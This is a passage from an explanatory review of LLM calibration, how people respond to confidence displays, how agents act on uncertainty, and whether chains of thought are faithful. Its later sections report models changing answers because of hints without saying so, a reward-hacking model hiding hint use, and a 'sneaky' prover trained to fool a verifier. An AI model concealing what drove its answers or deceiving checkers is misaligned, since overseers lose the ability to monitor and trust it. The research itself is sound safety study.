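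Later models also differ in calibration. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models as question-answering agents. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence above 90%. Its confidence in those answers averaged about 98%, but only about 82% of them were right. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated, though mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

The errors are larger in research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. Its probabilities were much too high to take literally, but they tended to be higher for the problems it did settle, so they would have been of some use for choosing which problem to try first.

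It is unclear whether longer reasoning helps. GPT-5 had a better Brier score at standard effort (0.117) and high effort (0.121) than at low effort (0.141). But *Don't Think Twice!* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) found that longer reasoning made models more overconfident when they predicted how sure climate scientists were of statements in United Nations reports. Predicting scientists' confidence is a different skill from judging one's own answers. Web search helped far more, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 89.3% of predictions right with it and 48.7% without it. However, the search may simply have found the reports, which print the scientists' confidence beside each statement.

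### Training for calibration

The outcome-only reward used for search agents is also the ordinary way to train models to reason, and it gives them no credit for admitting doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from this reward:

R = z − (q − z)²

Here z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the model's stated confidence. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. The average reward is then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20 if the stated confidence is 100%, and 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 if it is 60%.

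More generally, if the chance of being right is p, the model gets the highest average reward by stating p, and that reward is p². The model therefore still does best by finding the answer most likely to be right. This isn't true of some other penalties, such as the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors without limit. Under that score, an answer with a 30% chance of being right would get about −0.31 on average, even with honest confidence. A deliberately wrong answer marked 0% sure would get 0, so the model could learn to give wrong answers.

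Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The ordinary reward raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0% and reduced calibration error from 53 points to 37. With their reward, accuracy was 62.1% and calibration error was 3 points. On six other sets of questions, the ordinary reward increased the error from 40 points to 46, while theirs reduced it to 21. Ordinary training can therefore seem to improve calibration on the task it covers, because accuracy rises toward the model's high confidence, while making calibration worse on other tasks.

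In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) also have the model state its confidence in its reasoning. They penalise high confidence when the answer is wrong, and a mismatch between the two confidences when the answer is right. The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B trained on maths.

| Training | Accuracy on maths | Calibration error on maths | Accuracy on other questions | Calibration error on other questions |
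|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6% | 42 points | 51.4% | 34 points |
| Ordinary reward | 66.6% | 32 points | 47.2% | 48 points |
| Damani and colleagues' reward | 66.0% | 16 points | 51.0% | 22 points |
| RL-ARC | 66.1% | 15 points | 51.6% | 17 points |

Both calibration rewards barely reduce accuracy here. But an error of 17 points on unfamiliar questions is still large, and users often ask questions unlike those in training.

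### What people infer from an ordinary answer

Most chatbots do not display a confidence level, so people judge answers by their wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works with 301 participants and three models: GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. Each participant read 40 answers with explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers measured each model's own confidence from its token probabilities, which participants did not see.

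People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the default explanations. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, their calibration error was about 29 points, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic. The choice of questions may have contributed to this. The researchers included many hard questions to cover the full range of model confidence, and the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People used to better performance would naturally guess too high.

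That doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the measure of discrimination described above, the models' internal confidence scored 75% to 78% and people's estimates scored 59% to 60%, so the models' wording left out information that their confidence contained.

In a second experiment, the models wrote explanations of three lengths that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People gave higher estimates when the wording was surer and when the explanation was longer, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

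The researchers then kept only the estimates for which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In this subset, people's calibration and discrimination both moved closer to the model's. The analysis simulates a system that matches its wording to its confidence, since no participant used one.

Participants also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and matched wording did not make these more accurate, even though it improved their estimates. They could recognise a doubtful answer but did not know enough to replace it. They mostly agreed with the model, and when they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

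### Hedges in the right and wrong places

Poelitz and colleagues tested hedges with 210 people, who watched recordings of the puzzle task and judged, without seeing the board, whether the AI had picked the intended piece. With the AI's original messages, participants accepted 78% of wrong choices and could not tell right choices from wrong ones. When the messages described the chosen piece precisely and hedged on wrong choices, participants accepted 36% of the wrong choices and 74% of the right ones.

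This is close to a best case, because the researchers knew which choices were wrong and put the hedges there. In another version, they placed the hedges using the model's own uncertainty, which was barely better than chance at identifying errors (55%). These hedges could do more harm than good, since people deferred to them even when they were misplaced.

### Uncertainty per word, per step and per answer

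Villavicencio and colleagues compared uncertainty displays with different levels of detail. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could open links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw one percentage for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The last group saw the answer with uncertain words highlighted in red.

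| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with the AI | Opened a link | Searched the web | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 56% | 34% | 66% |
| For the whole answer | 66% | No significant change | No significant change | 62% |
| For each argument | 67% | 32% | 25% | 65% |
| For each word | 73% | No significant change | No significant change | 65% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Highlighted words made people agree with the AI more often, by about six points whether it was right or wrong, possibly because highlighting a few words makes the rest of the text look reliable.

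The diagram reduced checking instead. One participant who saw it said they had not checked because the AI seemed to have summarised all the key information. Participants who saw the diagram still searched the web about twice as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

The experiment doesn't show whether the level of detail alone caused these effects, because the displays also differed in other ways. The word scores came from token probabilities, and the other scores came from the model's own statements. The diagram also gave people arguments that the other displays did not present in that form, and these arguments may have reduced checking more than the percentages did.

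### When the displayed confidence is wrong

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people tried to identify cities from photos, first alone and then with an AI's advice. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its displayed confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

When the AI's stated confidence was accurate, people adopted 57% of its advice and their accuracy rose by 11.9 points. When the AI overstated its confidence, they adopted 70% of the advice, including more of the wrong advice, and gained only 7.2 points. When it understated its confidence, they adopted 40%, rejected more of the right advice and gained 6.5 points. Only 26% of people with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one noticed the problem.

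In a second experiment, the researchers told people whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback during practice. About three-quarters now recognised the problem, but they also lost trust in the AI's predictions. They followed less of the overconfident AI's wrong advice but also rejected more of its correct advice, and overall results did not improve significantly.

People can learn to correct for misleading confidence scores if they get enough feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge 50 predictions from an AI, using only its stated confidence, and told them after each judgment whether they were right. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten, about the same as with an AI whose confidence was not distorted (86%). When the scale was reversed, so that high confidence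 meant the AI was probably wrong, 44% of people failed to learn the reversal.

This was an unusually easy setting. Feedback was immediate, whereas an accountant may not learn for months that a payment was wrong. Someone who used the confidence scores perfectly could also have been right 97% of the time. Practice can't help much with a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, which assigned about the same confidence to almost every answer.

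Inflated confidence can sometimes help. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) used data on how people respond to advice to work out how to adjust the AI's confidence. Showing the AI as more confident than it was improved people's final answers across four tasks. This need not contradict the city photo results, since Vodrahalli and colleagues chose their adjustment to improve people's decisions, while the other study only shifted the average.

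Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, adjusted the numbers for a different reason. Research in behavioural economics suggests that people treat high probabilities as lower than they are, so a stated 90% feels like about 79%. The researchers therefore displayed roughly 90% when the calibrated chance was 80%. In experiments with rain forecasts and loan decisions, this made people's choices follow the predictions more closely, whereas calibration alone was not enough. But the original rain model was only about 9 points off, so calibration could improve it only a little, and people who follow a prediction more closely don't necessarily decide better. Software that uses the signal would still need the unadjusted number.

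### When does a display improve reliance?

Suppose the accountant has time to check 20 of 100 invoices, and the system is wrong about ten of them. If eight of the errors are among the 20 invoices with the lowest confidence, checking those will find eight errors, compared with an average of two for a random 20. The confidence percentages can be wrong without changing this result, as long as their order is right. Calibration matters more when the accountant must decide whether an 80% chance that the system is right is good enough to pay a large invoice unchecked.

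The accountant must also be able to find the right answer once they have a reason for doubt, which participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues often could not do. Evidence may help more here than a confidence score. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that displayed confidence did not strongly predict when people switched to an AI's answer in a quiz, but that explanations pointing to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. Checking also takes time. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), low displayed confidence made clinicians diagnosing breast cancer agree with the AI less and take longer.

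People also need to know what the number means. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users, who variously took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, the share of the answer that was right, or how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so they didn't need to. In an experiment with 5,151 people, confidence and source displays slightly changed how people saw the chatbot, but these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

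Sending only the most doubtful invoices for review, as in Microsoft's guidance, spares the accountant from having to interpret a percentage at all.

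## What do agents do with their own uncertainty?

An agent can act on a numerical uncertainty score, but it gains nothing from seeing that score presented as an amber light or the words "fairly sure". In *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, Zhang and colleagues argue that AI systems are increasingly using uncertainty to guide their actions. A score on a finished answer comes too late to improve it, so newer methods use uncertainty while the system is still working to decide which of several attempts to keep, and when to think longer, call a tool, stop or ask a person. Studies published later in 2026 tested several of these uses, with mixed results.

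### Voting among several attempts

A common way to get better answers from a model is to ask it the same question several times and return the most common answer. Researchers call this self-consistency. It works if the wrong answers are scattered, but every vote costs a full answer. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, tried to get more from fewer votes by giving confident attempts more weight. Their method, confidence-informed self-consistency (CISC), has four steps:

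1. The model answers the question several times, reasoning from the beginning each time.
2. After each attempt, the model rates its own answer, which gives a confidence score c.
3. Software turns the scores into weights that add up to 1: wᵢ = e^(cᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ e^(cⱼ/T)
4. Software adds up the weights behind each answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

Suppose five attempts at reading the valve contract produce two prices. Three give $44, which is wrong, with weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. The other two give $40, the right price, with weights of 0.9 and 0.8. A plain vote returns $44 by three to two, but the weighted vote returns $40 by 1.7 to 0.8.

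These weights were calculated without the third step. If the same five numbers are raw scores, the result depends on T. A larger T makes confidence count less, which brings the method closer to a plain vote. $40 wins with 54% of the weight when T = 1, but loses with 47% when T = 2. Taubenfeld and colleagues tuned T for each model and type of score on a tenth of their data.

CISC was tested on nine open models and four sets of maths and reasoning questions. The most useful score, P(True), comes from asking the model to mark its answer 1 or 0 and recording the probability it gives to "1". With this score, ten weighted attempts were as accurate as 18.6 unweighted ones on average, a 46% reduction. The rating adds only about 20 input tokens and one output token. When both methods used ten attempts, CISC was only 1.1% more accurate in relative terms, so its main benefit is reducing the number of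 attempts needed.

### The best score for a reader and the best for a vote

Taubenfeld and colleagues explain why the best-calibrated score need not work best in a vote. Suppose a model gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones right 5% of the time. Scores of 0.95 for every answer to an easy question and 0.05 for every answer to a hard one would be perfectly calibrated, and the accountant could use them to decide which answers to check. But five attempts at the same question would all get the same score, so the scores couldn't help to choose between them.

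Voting requires scores that separate right answers from wrong ones within a question. To measure this, the researchers paired right and wrong answers to the same question and counted how often the right one scored higher. The table compares that rate with calibration error, measured after a standard rescaling, and with the number of attempts CISC saved when it used ten.

| How the model's confidence was measured | Calibration error | Right answer scored higher | Attempts saved |
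|---|---|---|---|
| Stated as 0 or 1 | 0.5 points | 52.2% | 10% |
| Stated as 0 to 100 | 4.6 points | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the generated text | 9.0 points | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 3.0 points | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated score was the least useful for voting, but P(True), the second-best calibrated, was the most useful, so there is no simple trade-off between the two. Calibration is a poor measure of whether a score can separate two answers to the same question.

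Work on confidence displays may therefore only partly carry over to agents. Suppose a developer corrects an overconfident system by lowering its scores with a formula that preserves their order. The percentage the accountant sees becomes more accurate, but the ranking of the five attempts doesn't change. Training the model to recognise its own mistakes could improve both the percentage and the ranking.

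The best kind of score depends on the decision, not strictly on whether a person or an agent makes it. An agent that decides whether to pay an invoice or send it to the accountant has to compare different invoices, so it needs the same kind of score as the accountant.

### Does weighting still help?

Later results for weighted voting are less encouraging. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested seven ways of weighting votes on eight newer models and five sets of questions. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote after correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, five were, fewer than the 14 expected by chance. Weighted and plain votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time.

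Step-by-step reasoning may partly explain why weighting the votes did not clearly help. Althoubi switched reasoning on and off in the same models. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to agree with reasoning on. Most attempts failed on 14% of problems with reasoning on, against 37% with it off, so a weighted vote had less to correct. But half of the eight models were not reasoning, and weighting did not clearly help them either. In one model, a higher probability for the answer's tokens went with right answers when reasoning was off and wrong answers when it was on, so a developer who tuned the weights in one mode could make results worse in the other.

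*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found a small gain from weighted voting on trivia questions. With 16 attempts per question, a weighted vote was right 79.05% of the time, compared with 78.59% for a plain vote. Picking the single most confident attempt was right 77.75% of the time, while a perfect selector would have reached 87.19%.

*Beyond Confidence* (2026) points out that a search agent rates its answer with the retrieved documents still in its context, so misleading documents may affect the rating as well as the answer. If every attempt finds the same email quoting $44, all five could give a wrong answer with high confidence.

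### Thinking longer and calling tools

A system can also use uncertainty to decide when to do more computation. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) presents CATTS, a method for agents that use websites. The model votes on what to do at each step, and CATTS uses extra computation only when the vote is close. On three benchmarks, it beat majority voting by up to 11.8% and used fewer tokens than a system that gave every step extra computation. Giving every step more computation soon stopped helping, and a separate arbiter model sometimes overruled choices that most votes supported.

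The same idea works within a single line of reasoning. MUR, a method from Zhang and colleagues, tracks uncertainty across the steps and assigns more thinking to the uncertain ones. It cut computation by more than half and improved accuracy.

Early methods in the survey for deciding when to call a tool have the model draft an answer and look things up only if its uncertainty is high. Later ones train the agent to recognise the limits of its knowledge. Most of these methods do not address what to do when the tool returns a wrong result.

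*Nudgeability* (2026) tested whether models respond sensibly to doubt when choosing between answering directly and using a tool. The researchers inserted one sentence of confidence or doubt into a model's reasoning and left the rest unchanged. Replacing confidence with doubt changed how often models used the tool by a median of 20.6 percentage points, and by 53 to 70 points in the larger commercially hosted models. But only 42% of the changed decisions were on the right problems, about 2 points better than a random choice, so the models barely distinguished problems where they needed the tool from those where they didn't.

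### How errors build up over a long run

If an agent must complete 20 steps to process an invoice, and each independently has a 95% chance of success, the whole run has a 36% chance of success (0.95²⁰). In practice the steps usually depend on one another, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that multiplying their chances can then give a badly wrong answer. If two steps each succeed half the time, multiplying gives 25%. But if both depend on whether the same scan is legible, they succeed or fail together, and the true chance is 50%. If each succeeds only when the other fails, the true chance is zero. A confidence of 50% in each step is calibrated in all these cases, so an agent can be calibrated at every step and still misjudge the whole run.

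The researchers measured the effect on simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps. They counted a step as correct if it did not take the agent further from its goal. For the small model Qwen3.5-9B, 62% of runs completed the first 20 steps without a mistake, compared with the 49% implied by multiplying the success rates of those steps.

Lin and colleagues also asked agents at every step how likely the whole run was to succeed. For each stage, the table shows the average forecast minus the actual success rate of the runs that had reached it, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean overconfidence.

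| Task and model | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions, Qwen2.5-32B | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Multi-step questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| Household tasks, Qwen3.5-9B | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Household tasks, Llama-3.1-8B | +30.1 | +83.2 |

All four agents were badly overconfident late in their runs, although Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 forecasts. Successful runs tend to finish early, so a household run that is still going at step 45 will probably fail, and the forecasts did not reflect this. On the household tasks, the step count predicted success better than the agent's own forecast. For Qwen, discrimination was 76% with the step count and 53% with the forecast, where 50% is chance. For Llama it was 77% and 29%, so its higher forecasts tended to come from runs that failed. The step count was much less useful on the multi-step questions, where runs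 averaged only about three steps.

In the household tasks, the first mistake came about a third of the way through a run for Qwen and a fifth of the way for Llama, and both models' average confidence in that step was about 85%. In roughly six out of ten of these runs, the agent later got at least as close to the goal as it had been before the mistake. Yet only 10% of Qwen's runs with a mistake succeeded, and 8% of Llama's. Lin and colleagues say recovering left too few steps to finish the task. Harder tasks probably also produced both more mistakes and more failures.

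### Can an agent tell that it is going to fail?

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park et al., 2026) argues that methods built for single answers suit agents poorly because an agent can reduce its uncertainty as it works. A booking agent may start without knowing the customer's dates or budget, then ask for them or look them up. On simulated customer-service tasks, the researchers averaged three standard uncertainty scores over each run and tested whether they predicted failure. The scores' discrimination between failed and successful runs ranged from 47% to 69%. In one set of tasks, uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones.

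*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) compared several ways to score an agent's confidence, using five models and four sets of tool-use tasks. Scores from token probabilities need no extra model calls and averaged 63% on discrimination, but they were unstable. For one model, using the first step's score instead of the average over all steps reduced discrimination from 73% to 23%. Having the model judge its own record of the run takes one more call and averaged 69%. Running the whole task three more times and comparing the actions averaged 71%. These averages are optimistic because they use the best version of each method for each model and set of tasks. No method was reliable across all models and tasks.

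Running an agent repeatedly to see whether its actions agree also requires a test environment where those actions have no real effects. An invoice agent, for example, cannot pay a real supplier four times to make the comparison.

The best results come from *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents answering hard research questions. The researchers asked five open models for a confidence score at every step. The score at the last step had an average discrimination of 85%. Halfway through a run, however, none of the scores they tested had a discrimination above 60%, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 70%.

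They attribute this to agents changing direction. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, agents changed approach at least once in 87% of runs, and 8.5 times in the average run. In one example, an agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, but the low scores were for searches it was about to abandon. Its confidence rose to 95% once it had combined the clues and found the right man.

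These studies probably disagree partly because they took the score at different points in the run. Oh and colleagues averaged it over the whole run, which mixes the informative last step with many uninformative earlier ones. The tasks also differ, and a research question ends in a single answer that the model can check against the clues.

Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence is low, which worked better in their experiments than intervening during the run. This suits research, where a failed attempt wastes only time and computation. For an agent that pays invoices, a confidence check is probably most useful just before the payment, when the agent has gathered all its evidence but has not yet done anything irreversible.

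### When should an agent ask?

When an agent asks a person for help, its uncertainty signal helps both of them. The agent uses the signal to decide when to stop, and the person sees a question instead of a percentage. The question may be easier to act on because the person may be the only one who knows the answer. For example, the agent might ask an accountant which of two contracts applies, or whether to reject an invoice or pay the lower price.

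The survey distinguishes three responses to uncertainty, from simple to advanced: declining to act, identifying the cause, and choosing a question that will resolve the uncertainty. The right remedy depends on the cause. If the instructions are ambiguous, the agent should ask, since no search will reveal what the accountant wants. If the agent lacks a fact, it should usually look it up, because the accountant may not know it either.

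A rule that Lin and colleagues describe compares the costs. The agent should hand over a decision when

expected loss if the agent decides > expected loss if the person decides + cost of asking

Suppose the invoice is for 1,000 valves, so the $4 difference puts $4,000 at stake. If the agent has a 15% chance of being wrong, its expected loss from deciding alone is $600. If the accountant has a 2% chance of being wrong and asking takes $20 of their time, the expected cost of asking is $100, so the agent should ask. For ten valves, the figures are $6 and $20.80, so it should decide alone. In this invented example, the same 85% confidence justifies asking about the large order but not the small one. An overconfident agent that claimed 99% would estimate its loss on the large order at $40 and pay without asking.

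To choose a question, the agent can estimate how much each possible answer would reduce its uncertainty about what the person wants:

value of question q = H(intent) − average H(intent after the answer to q)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals one bit when two possibilities are equally likely. If the agent thinks the accountant is equally likely to mean either of two contracts, asking which contract applies has a value of one bit. However unsure the agent is about something else, asking about it has no value unless the answer would help distinguish between the contracts.

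### How often do deployed agents ask?

The best evidence comes from coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect the figures.

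The reasons for stopping also suggest that not every stop reflects uncertainty. Claude, which classified the sessions, attributed 35% of its stops to offering a choice between approaches and 13% to clarifying a vague request. Another 12% were requests for passwords or other access, which an agent needs however confident it is.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code asked for clarification in only 3.0% to 3.2% of turns in sessions that open-source developers had chosen to record. Users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and objected to its work, for example by correcting it or reporting a failure, after about 46% of prompts. The paper says Claude stopped much less often than Anthropic reported, but the two groups of users differ, and the definitions of a stop may differ too.

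Neither study shows how often the agent should have asked a question. Users often objected to the agent's work, which suggests that asking would sometimes have helped, but they may also have objected to work that no question could have improved.

In experiments with known gaps in the instructions, coding agents that decide for themselves whether to ask often miss necessary questions, according to *CONTRA* (2026). An older method, ClarifyGPT, has the model write several programs and asks about the points where they behave differently. The person then settles the kind of disagreement that CISC settles by a vote. But ClarifyGPT asks many unnecessary questions. CONTRA filters the candidate questions and uses each reply to decide whether to ask another. With a limit of five questions, it balanced missed and unnecessary questions better than the other methods tested, on all four models.

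The timing of an agent's questions also matters. *SWE-Clar* (2026) compared agents that asked all their questions before writing any code with agents that could keep asking as they worked. With one model, 30 tasks succeeded only when the questions came first, and 7 only when the agent could keep asking. With the other model, the counts were 29 and 3. The agents that could keep asking may have done worse because they struggled to fit late answers into code they had already written.

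## Are explanations for the reader or for the model?

People use the word "explanation" for three different texts. Suppose the invoice agent rejects the $44 invoice and the accountant asks why. The model replies that the contract fixes the price at $40 until December. This is a justification written after the decision, so it cannot have improved that decision. Before deciding, the model may also have written out its reasoning as it found the pricing clause, looked for amendments and compared the prices. Researchers call this a chain of thought, and the model can draw on it when it writes the decision. The product may then show the accountant a third text, a summary of the chain of thought.

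Anthropic's developer interface separates the reasoning text meant for people from the text meant for the model. Developers receive a summary of Claude's chain of thought, never the raw text, and can switch the summary off. Their program also receives an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which it sends back unchanged when Claude continues a conversation or uses tools. The program can drop this copy, but Claude then no longer sees its earlier reasoning, according to Anthropic's support pages. Anthropic's *extended thinking* guide for the Claude 4 models states that developers pay for the full reasoning, not the shorter summary. OpenAI's models can also reason between tool calls, according to the company's *Reasoning models* guide, so an agent can revise its plan after each search result.

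The model therefore uses the chain of thought, and the reader uses the summary and the justification, though the justification can also influence the model later if the conversation continues. To learn what the reasoning contributes to the agent's work, an experimenter has to stop the model from writing it, or drop the encrypted copy, and see whether later steps get worse, because hiding the summary is not enough.

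### How written reasoning became a tool

Wei and colleagues (2022) showed that a language model answers more accurately when prompted to write out its steps first. The steps were in ordinary language, so a person could follow them too. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, point out that the same text can serve as a natural justification for the answer.

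Developers then concentrated on what helped the model. They trained models on examples of reasoning and later used reinforcement learning. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with the recent breakthroughs. Much of this training rewards only the outcome, which does nothing to keep the reasoning steps readable. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites experiments in which models reached correct answers through reasoning text that did not have to make sense to a reader.

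This is the clearest case of repurposing among the five components. Text that looked like an explanation for people became part of how the model works, and the leading companies now show people a summary instead.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Lanham and colleagues tested how much Claude's answers depended on its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning short, paraphrased it or inserted mistakes. The answers depended heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and much less in others. A chain of thought can therefore be useful to the model in general and still be a poor guide to why it gave a particular answer.

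### Does the reasoning mention what changed the answer?

Researchers often test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by asking a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the stated reasoning mentions the hint.

acknowledgement rate = changed answers whose reasoning credits the hint ÷ all answers changed by the hint

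In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested models with six kinds of hint and measured how often the models' reasoning mentioned a hint they had used. The rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length is not a reliable sign of candour.

Young repeated the design with 12 open models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, or about 29% of the hinted runs. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did. Models were least likely to acknowledge consistency hints (35.5%) and sycophancy hints (53.9%), which appeal to someone's opinion.

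These rates are less exact than they look because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young classified the same 10,276 cases using three methods, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For sycophancy hints, two of the methods agreed barely more often than would be expected by chance.

Young also searched for keywords in the reasoning and the final answer separately. About 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but the gap may exist only because answers are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, an accountant who reads only the answer would usually not learn that a remark in the supplier's email had changed the decision.

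Some researchers think the hint test is too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also points out that a model may mention the hint in a final check even though the hint played no part in its reasoning, so searching for mentions of the hint can mislead in both directions.

Reasoning can be incomplete without being false. The professor's opinion might lead a model to examine option C first and find a reasonable argument for it. That argument would help produce the answer, but the reader would not know why the model had started with C. *Thought Branches* (2025) distinguishes this gradual bias from a hint that produces plainly illogical steps. To tell them apart, its method restarts the model many times from different points in the reasoning and measures how each sentence shifts the final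 answers.

For safety monitoring, the important question is whether a model leaves out the influences that matter most. The evidence Young reviews is mixed. On 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This would be reassuring if it held more widely, but Chen and colleagues found that a model trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Baker and colleagues argue that a chain of thought can help catch misbehaviour even if it is incomplete. That seems right, and it supports having monitors read the chain of thought, but it gives an accountant little reason to trust the summary.

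### Solutions that people can check

A reader who only wants to know whether an answer is right may not need a faithful account of how the model found it. A clear proof would be enough, even if the model found the answer some other way. Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, call this clarity legibility and studied it on grade-school maths problems.

Researchers first trained a model from the GPT-4 family with a reward for correct answers only. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. As training went on, the contractors became slower and less accurate, especially on problems the model could not reliably solve, where a human check is most useful.

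Their remedy was a game between a "prover", which writes solutions, and a smaller "verifier", which scores them. Ideally, the game would produce two properties:

- **Completeness:** the helpful prover solves every problem correctly, and the verifier accepts its solutions.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from a prover of the same type that is trying to deceive it.

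Training only approximates this, in repeated rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. The prover receives an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". The helpful role calls for convincing right solutions, and the sneaky role for convincing wrong ones.
3. The new solutions go into the verifier's training examples for the next round.

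The reward that worked best was

R = (2c − 1)(2h − 1)V′ if V′ > 0, and −1 otherwise

Here c is 1 if the solution is right and 0 if it is wrong, h is 1 for the helpful role and 0 for the sneaky one, and V′ is the verifier's score minus the average score for that batch. A helpful solution that scores 0.8 above average gets a reward of 0.8 if it is right and −0.8 if it is wrong. For a sneaky solution, the signs are reversed. The prover gets −1 for any solution that scores at or below average, even if it is right.

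Over the rounds, contractors became better and faster at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as they had judged the untrained model's, and the prover solved substantially more problems than the untrained model. It still solved only about 60% of problems, while the model trained only for correctness solved about 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a legibility tax.

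It surprised Kirchner and colleagues that solutions a small model could check were also easier for people to check, since no person took part in the training. However, the problems were easy, and the training only works on problems with known answers. Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth it became unstable, and with a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. The game also trains a "sneaky" prover to deceive. In a pilot study that they describe as potentially flawed, contractors became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors as the rounds went on.

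Part of the legibility tax may arise because the prover's chain of thought was also the solution that people read, so pressure to make it readable could interfere with the reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model reason without that pressure and training another to turn the result into a readable proof.

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) tried this with small models. They trained a solver for correctness, froze it, and trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a verifier could check them. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 problems.

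| Model | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |

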